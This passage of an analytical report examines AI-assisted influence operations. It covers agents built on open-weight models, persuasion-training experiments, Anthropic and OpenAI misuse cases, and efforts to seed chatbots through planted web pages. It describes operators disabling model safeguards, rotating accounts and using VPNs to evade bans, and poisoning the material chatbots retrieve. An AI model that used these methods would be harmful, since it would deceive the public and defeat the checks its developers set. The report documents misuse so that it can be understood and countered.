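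No one has shown that GoLaxy trained or fine-tuned a language model. Ohlberg writes that Chinese firms either add DeepSeek's R1 model to their products directly or use it as the basis for their own, but does not say that GoLaxy did the second. The Academy certainly had people who could train a language model, since its Institute of Automation had built YAYI 2 with Wenge. GoLaxy seems to have put its effort into data, target lists and accounts instead.

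### Why the party-state buys from firms

The Chinese Communist Party sees hostile public opinion as a threat to its rule, and officials who let a scandal spread online can damage their careers. In 2016 the central government made units at every level responsible for responding quickly to such incidents, so courts, hospitals, universities and tax bureaus began buying monitoring services. According to Ohlberg, the party turned to companies because its own institutions could not build the technology at the scale it wanted.

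Many of these companies also sell software for managing online commentators. Commentators are plentiful in China, where the Communist Youth League alone organises 20 million part-time volunteers. Skilled staff who can write in foreign languages are much scarcer, so language models are more useful for operations abroad. Even officials in small cities want coverage of Western platforms, because Chinese citizens and emigrants also post there.

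This market weakens Musser's argument that no single Chinese office would both pay for a custom model and collect the savings, because a firm that sells to thousands of offices could charge them all. But no vendor dominates the market and many offer similar products, so each could recover only part of the savings, and its competitors could download DeepSeek for free.

### The same kind of service on a rented model

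In April 2025 Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described a working service that resembled the last two steps of GoPro. According to the report, a commercial operator was using Anthropic's model Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients from several countries. The clients had different political aims, none concerning the United States. Their messages resembled those of state-backed campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm a link to any government.

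The operator gave each account a persona with political views. The operator used Claude to decide whether that persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, and to write any comment in the appropriate language. Claude was also used to write instructions for image generators and evaluate the results. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users. Nothing went viral, but virality is a poor measure of success here because the operator was trying to build long-term engagement around moderate views.

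The evidence that this system worked is much stronger than the evidence for GoPro, because Anthropic could see what the operator asked Claude to do before banning the account.

### Whether training a model to persuade pays

A specialised model might still be worth the money if it persuaded more people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this on 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant exchanged messages with one of 19 models, ranging from a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the results with a control group.

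They tried two kinds of persuasion training. In one, they fine-tuned Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. In the other, they used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The chat model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest score.

| Change | Average gain, in percentage points |
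|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama models on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Adding the reward model to Llama models | 2.32 |
| Adding the reward model to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Prompting for facts and evidence instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Tailoring messages to the individual | 0.43 |
| Using a model with ten times the training compute | 1.59 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

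The reward model raised the small Llama-3.1-8B's score from about 6 points to about 9, level with or ahead of the older GPT-4o. This is the best evidence that a propagandist with little money could benefit from specialised training. But adding a single line to the prompt raised scores about as much as the reward model did, at no cost and on any model. The two methods can be used together, since the reward model chose among replies written under the same prompt.

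Another alternative is to download a larger model. Llama-3.1-405B was trained with about 50 times as much compute as the 8B version. Among open models that Hackenburg and colleagues had trained for conversation in the same way, persuasion rose by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. On that trend, the larger model would gain about 3 points, the same as the 8B version gained from the reward model. The larger model also costs more to run.

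The researchers built the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, so even the small Llama relied on a model run by OpenAI to choose its replies. A propagandist could try to build a substitute from an open-weight model, but would still need the conversations to train it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid participants £12 an hour in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. At that rate, 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000, plus the cost of running the models and surveys. A state could easily afford this, but the reward model would make a strong commercial model only about half a point more persuasive.

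The small effect of tailoring weakens GoLaxy's sales pitch. The models in the 2025 experiments had participants' opinions and, in some conditions, details such as age, education and party, yet no method of tailoring added more than a point. GoLaxy's profiles may be more useful for deciding whom to approach than what to tell them.

Packing a conversation with checkable claims did make it more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. When the researchers prompted the newer GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But telling Llama-3.1-405B to invent information did not clearly make it more persuasive.

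### From paid conversations to covert posts

These participants had agreed to take part, had passed a short writing test and knew they might be talking to an AI. They stayed for an average of nine minutes, though they could have left after two turns and still been paid. Someone scrolling past a fake account's comment has no such reason to pay attention. Conversation was also more persuasive than a single 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. CopyCop publishes articles, which don't let readers argue back, and most comments are far shorter than 200 words.

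The 2026 study came closer to covert conditions, because nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. General-purpose models, prompted to use information but not trained to persuade, beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. The models' replies came almost instantly and averaged 294 words, so a fake account that wrote this way would look like a machine.

When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to a debater's pace, about 50 words every minute and a half, participants found them more human. The models also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which erased their lead over debaters who had practised against the AI. That drop was larger than the gain the reward model had given the Llama models in 2025.

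The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. An account that talks to the same people for months might do better, but the experiments did not test repeated contact. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade, so a mass campaign may gain more from reach than from better arguments. GoLaxy's reach depended on fake accounts, which it was struggling to create.

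## 2026: agents on open-weight models and attempts to influence chatbots

GoLaxy had advertised fake accounts that needed almost no staff. In 2026 other groups ran similar accounts using AI agents based on free Chinese models. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out a series of actions with little human direction.

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, 18 September 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had released hundreds of AI agents on social media. The agents opened fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages. US officials called it one of the first times that agents running on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. In most cases, the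 operators had turned off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse such work.

The reporters relied on security researchers and on US officials who weren't authorised to speak publicly. Investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups, and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. People who knew the campaigns called them crude. Meta had reported in August that it had seen Iranian and Israeli campaigns using AI, but gave no details, so outsiders have little technical evidence to check.

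The Iranian accounts posed as Americans living in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party. They had nearly 80,000 followers, according to a reprint of the Times article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). That is far more than the roughly 2,000 that STOIC's Instagram accounts had in 2024, but nobody has established how many of the 80,000 were real.

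More is public about IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm that former employees of the spyware company NSO Group founded in 2023. A US security official said its agents had created thousands of accounts, which replied to posts about Israel's October election and published content both for and against Prime Minister Netanyahu. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, confirmed that the firm had built agents on DeepSeek but called the work defensive research and denied running influence campaigns. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, he also said that IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts, only about 1,000 of which worked, and that the agents' comments were not very successful. If he is right, people rather than agents handled the first stage of this campaign, obtaining the accounts. Posting on both sides is consistent with defensive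 research, but also with demonstrating a product to clients.

### What the money buys

Nobody has reported that any of these groups trained a new model. They paid for software that uses a free one. A typical agent of this kind works in a loop. The software collects new posts and replies, and sends them to the model with a description of the persona and the campaign's aims. The model chooses an action, such as a comment, and the software performs it through a web browser. The software then saves a note of what happened to keep the persona consistent, and starts again. The operators also need accounts, phone numbers and internet addresses that a platform won't link to each other.

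Musser's equation changes when nobody reviews the drafts. The reviewer's wages disappear, but an agent may call the model many times for one post, to read a thread, pick a target and check the result. If it makes k calls at a price of IC each, and a share p of its posts are usable, a usable post costs

k × IC / p

At 20 calls per post, with half the posts usable and Musser's lowest price of $0.0006 a call, a usable post costs 2.4 cents, compared with his average of 44 cents for a human writer. These figures are only illustrative and exclude the cost of accounts. An agent publishes its bad drafts along with its good ones, and a bad post can get an account banned. According to Sellek's figures, IntelEye bought ten accounts for every one that worked.

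Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the Times that open models allow a new level of autonomy, because no company can shut them down. But operators can also automate much of their work on a rented model.

### Renting continues

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. One person in rural Bangladesh wrote a program that used Claude to generate batches of 15 invented headlines, three full stories and 15 prompts for image generators. A second program queued the resulting videos on YouTube. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection, which suggests that a ban was a fairly minor inconvenience.

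In another case, people linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK shared an agent whose long-term memory held banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. They had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live conversations with his contacts in his name.

The table lists some of Anthropic's other cases alongside operations from two OpenAI reports, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026). Categories refer to the Breakout Scale.

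| Operator | Rented model | Main uses | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dark Clark", Russia | ChatGPT | Internal reports; fake leaked documents; scripts for audio recordings | Category 5 |
| "Bogus Bylines", Iran | ChatGPT | Editing articles and pitching them to editors; comments | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; little reaction to comments |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Claude | Campaign plans, manuals, personas and lists of targets | Category 3 |
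| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Claude | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts and forged government documents | Category 4 |
| LKM Company, France | Claude | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Category 2 |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, Turkey | Claude | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysia | Category 2 |
| Official or contractor working for the UAE | Claude | Running about 300 fake accounts; writing testimony for a UN body | Category 3 |
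| Probably a private Chinese technology company | ChatGPT | Comments and images blaming US data centres for high electricity prices | Little or no authentic engagement |

Dark Clark ran a fake research institute, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. The institute claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and hired real researchers there, who wrote much of what it published and apparently didn't know they worked for Russians. Some of the operation's false claims, mostly about Ukraine, spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

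Category 5 is the second-highest score, and OpenAI had never before disrupted an operation at that level. But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to make campaign material.

OpenAI found signs of a link between Dark Clark and Politology, a Russian organisation that reportedly took over influence work from the late Yevgeny Prigozhin. Prigozhin founded the Internet Research Agency, whose wages Musser used in his estimates. Anthropic connected the Central African operation to Politology too. If both companies are right, Politology was renting models from two American developers.

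The three Iranian bodies also used a rented model, Claude, largely for office work. They had it write doctrine manuals and planning documents for a ministry, including an organisational plan for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic thought this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. One of the bodies ran a "content factory" in which dozens of activists repackaged material from the security services for more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Claude is blocked in Iran, so the operators used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach it, but they told Claude where they worked.

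A rented model can also be used to write software. BBS, a firm based in Istanbul, had Claude write the software for its election platform, including a system for targeting voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies and routines to make new accounts look genuine before they were used. Anthropic can close the customer's account, but the code Claude has already written will still run, and its owner could connect it to a downloaded model.

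A free model doesn't have to match the best commercial ones to be useful for influence operations. The operators in Anthropic's influence cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable or Mythos, although stricter safeguards on those two models may be part of the reason.

### Who gets an audience

The operations that reached many people usually did so through outlets that already had an audience. The Central African operation broadcast daily on a local radio station, and one of the outlets that ran the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. LKM had to build an audience for its 70 sites from scratch, and Anthropic found little real engagement with them.

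OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian network called Rybar, whose operators generated posts with ChatGPT. Some of these posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thought this was probably because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular than others. The operators also used ChatGPT to work on proposals for campaigns in Africa, which covered local agents and large events as well as online work. The most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

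None of these figures shows whether anyone changed their mind. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), Renée DiResta, a co-author of the 2023 study, accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

### Operators who also had their own models

The clearest case of an operation using both rented and self-hosted models is Chinese. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign seemed to have gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, and the refusal had delayed the operators by about two weeks at most.

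The user's other reports described "cyber special operations" with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally deployed models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The only evidence that the operations used these models is the reports of one official, who may have had reason to make the work sound impressive. OpenAI did find hashtags and memes online that matched the description of the Takaichi campaign, but they attracted very little attention. The most popular meme it found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and the user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. OpenAI did not establish which model, if any, did the work that ChatGPT had refused.

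This user had DeepSeek and Qwen but still went back to ChatGPT for editing. The private company in the table also used ChatGPT, probably while working for provincial governments. In its June report, OpenAI called it ironic that Chinese operators had chosen American AI to criticise American AI, and said it could not determine why. Perhaps the contractor had no access to the police's models, or its staff chose the most convenient tool, as Musser had thought propagandists might.

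Some of the other operators had their own systems, which can be mistaken for their own models. The person working for the UAE, for example, used Claude to run an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform, with a file of standing instructions to help dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood.

Neither the Times article nor the AI companies' reports describe a language model that Iran trained for influence operations. The Iranian campaigns they describe used ChatGPT, Claude or downloaded Chinese models. Recorded Future (2025) said Iran would struggle to develop AI itself because its isolation limits its access to technology and skilled people, and because government control stifles private companies. It expected Iran to look to China and Russia for help.

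### Seeding other companies' chatbots

A propagandist can also try to influence the models that the audience already uses. Seeding chatbots means publishing material so that other companies' models will learn or retrieve it and then repeat it. If a developer collects the material to train a new model, it could take many months to have any effect. Web search is quicker. Many chatbots look up pages when a user asks a question, so a planted page can affect answers as soon as the search tool finds it.

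Recorded Future's *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections* notes that by 2025 researchers had accused Portal Kombat, a network of pro-Russian news sites, of manipulating chatbots in this way. A leaked planning file from the Social Design Agency, the Kremlin contractor behind Doppelganger, shows that the agency wanted to do the same. Delfi Estonia obtained the file, and an English translation appeared as *Projects 2026*. Two of the file's eight projects are "self-populating knowledge bases", which the translation's introduction describes as imitations of Wikipedia meant to outrank the original in search results.

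The German knowledge base already held more than 200,000 pages, according to the agency. Its monthly targets were:

- editing 100 articles and making 100 images for them
- promoting the edited articles in search engines 200 times through "behavioural factors", which probably means simulated clicks and visits
- "training" six AI platforms on the edited articles 500 times

The Armenian version had over 50,000 pages and the same monthly targets. These figures come from the agency itself, which has a record of doubtful claims about its output, and nobody has verified them.

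At 100 articles a month, the agency would edit 1,200 pages a year, or about 0.6% of the German collection. The rest would presumably make the site look like a real encyclopedia, much as rewritten news makes CopyCop's sites look real. "Training" is harder to interpret. An outsider can't retrain ChatGPT or a similar service, so the agency may have meant asking chatbots about its articles or giving them links to read. The numbers don't match an obvious procedure either, since putting 100 articles through six platforms once each would take 600 sessions.

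None of the eight projects involves building a language model. Seeding can replace some of what a custom model would do. A propagandist who built the slanted summarising tool that Goldstein and colleagues imagined would still have to persuade people to use it, whereas a planted page can slant the answers of a chatbot that people already use and perhaps trust. The chatbot's developer also pays to train and run it. But the propagandist gives up control, because the chatbot's answers may not reflect the page or may contradict it, and the developer can block the site.

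### Testing whether it works

The Global Disinformation Index, a group that assesses disinformation risks on news sites, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and the French model Mistral Large for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Data voids are topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. The researchers based their questions on these topics and examined 128 answers from each model about contested or false claims.

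| Result | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, answers that presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, answers that flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

Claude therefore presented a contested claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%. Answers to the same question also varied. When the researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, it sometimes found no evidence of the capture and sometimes stated it as fact.

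The test shows that these models repeat Russian claims, but not whether they do so because someone planted the claims to influence chatbots. Russia's Defence Ministry and the news agency TASS announce captured villages for human readers, and would do so even without chatbots. The test did not compare the models' answers from before and after someone planted a claim.

They came closer to testing causation when they blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches and compared 34 matched answers. The block reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 to one. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, and the sample was too small to detect any but a large effect. Claude may have found the same claims on sites that weren't blocked.

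The 70% figure is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose topics with almost no competing coverage. Such topics are the easiest to seed, but few people are likely to ask a chatbot about Volnoye. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods 15% of the time when the news-rating company NewsGuard tested it with prompts written like those of typical users. Every time it repeated a falsehood, it cited Russian state-affiliated media. In seven earlier audits, from March 2025 to February 2026, Claude had cited such media in only 4% of its answers to similar prompts.
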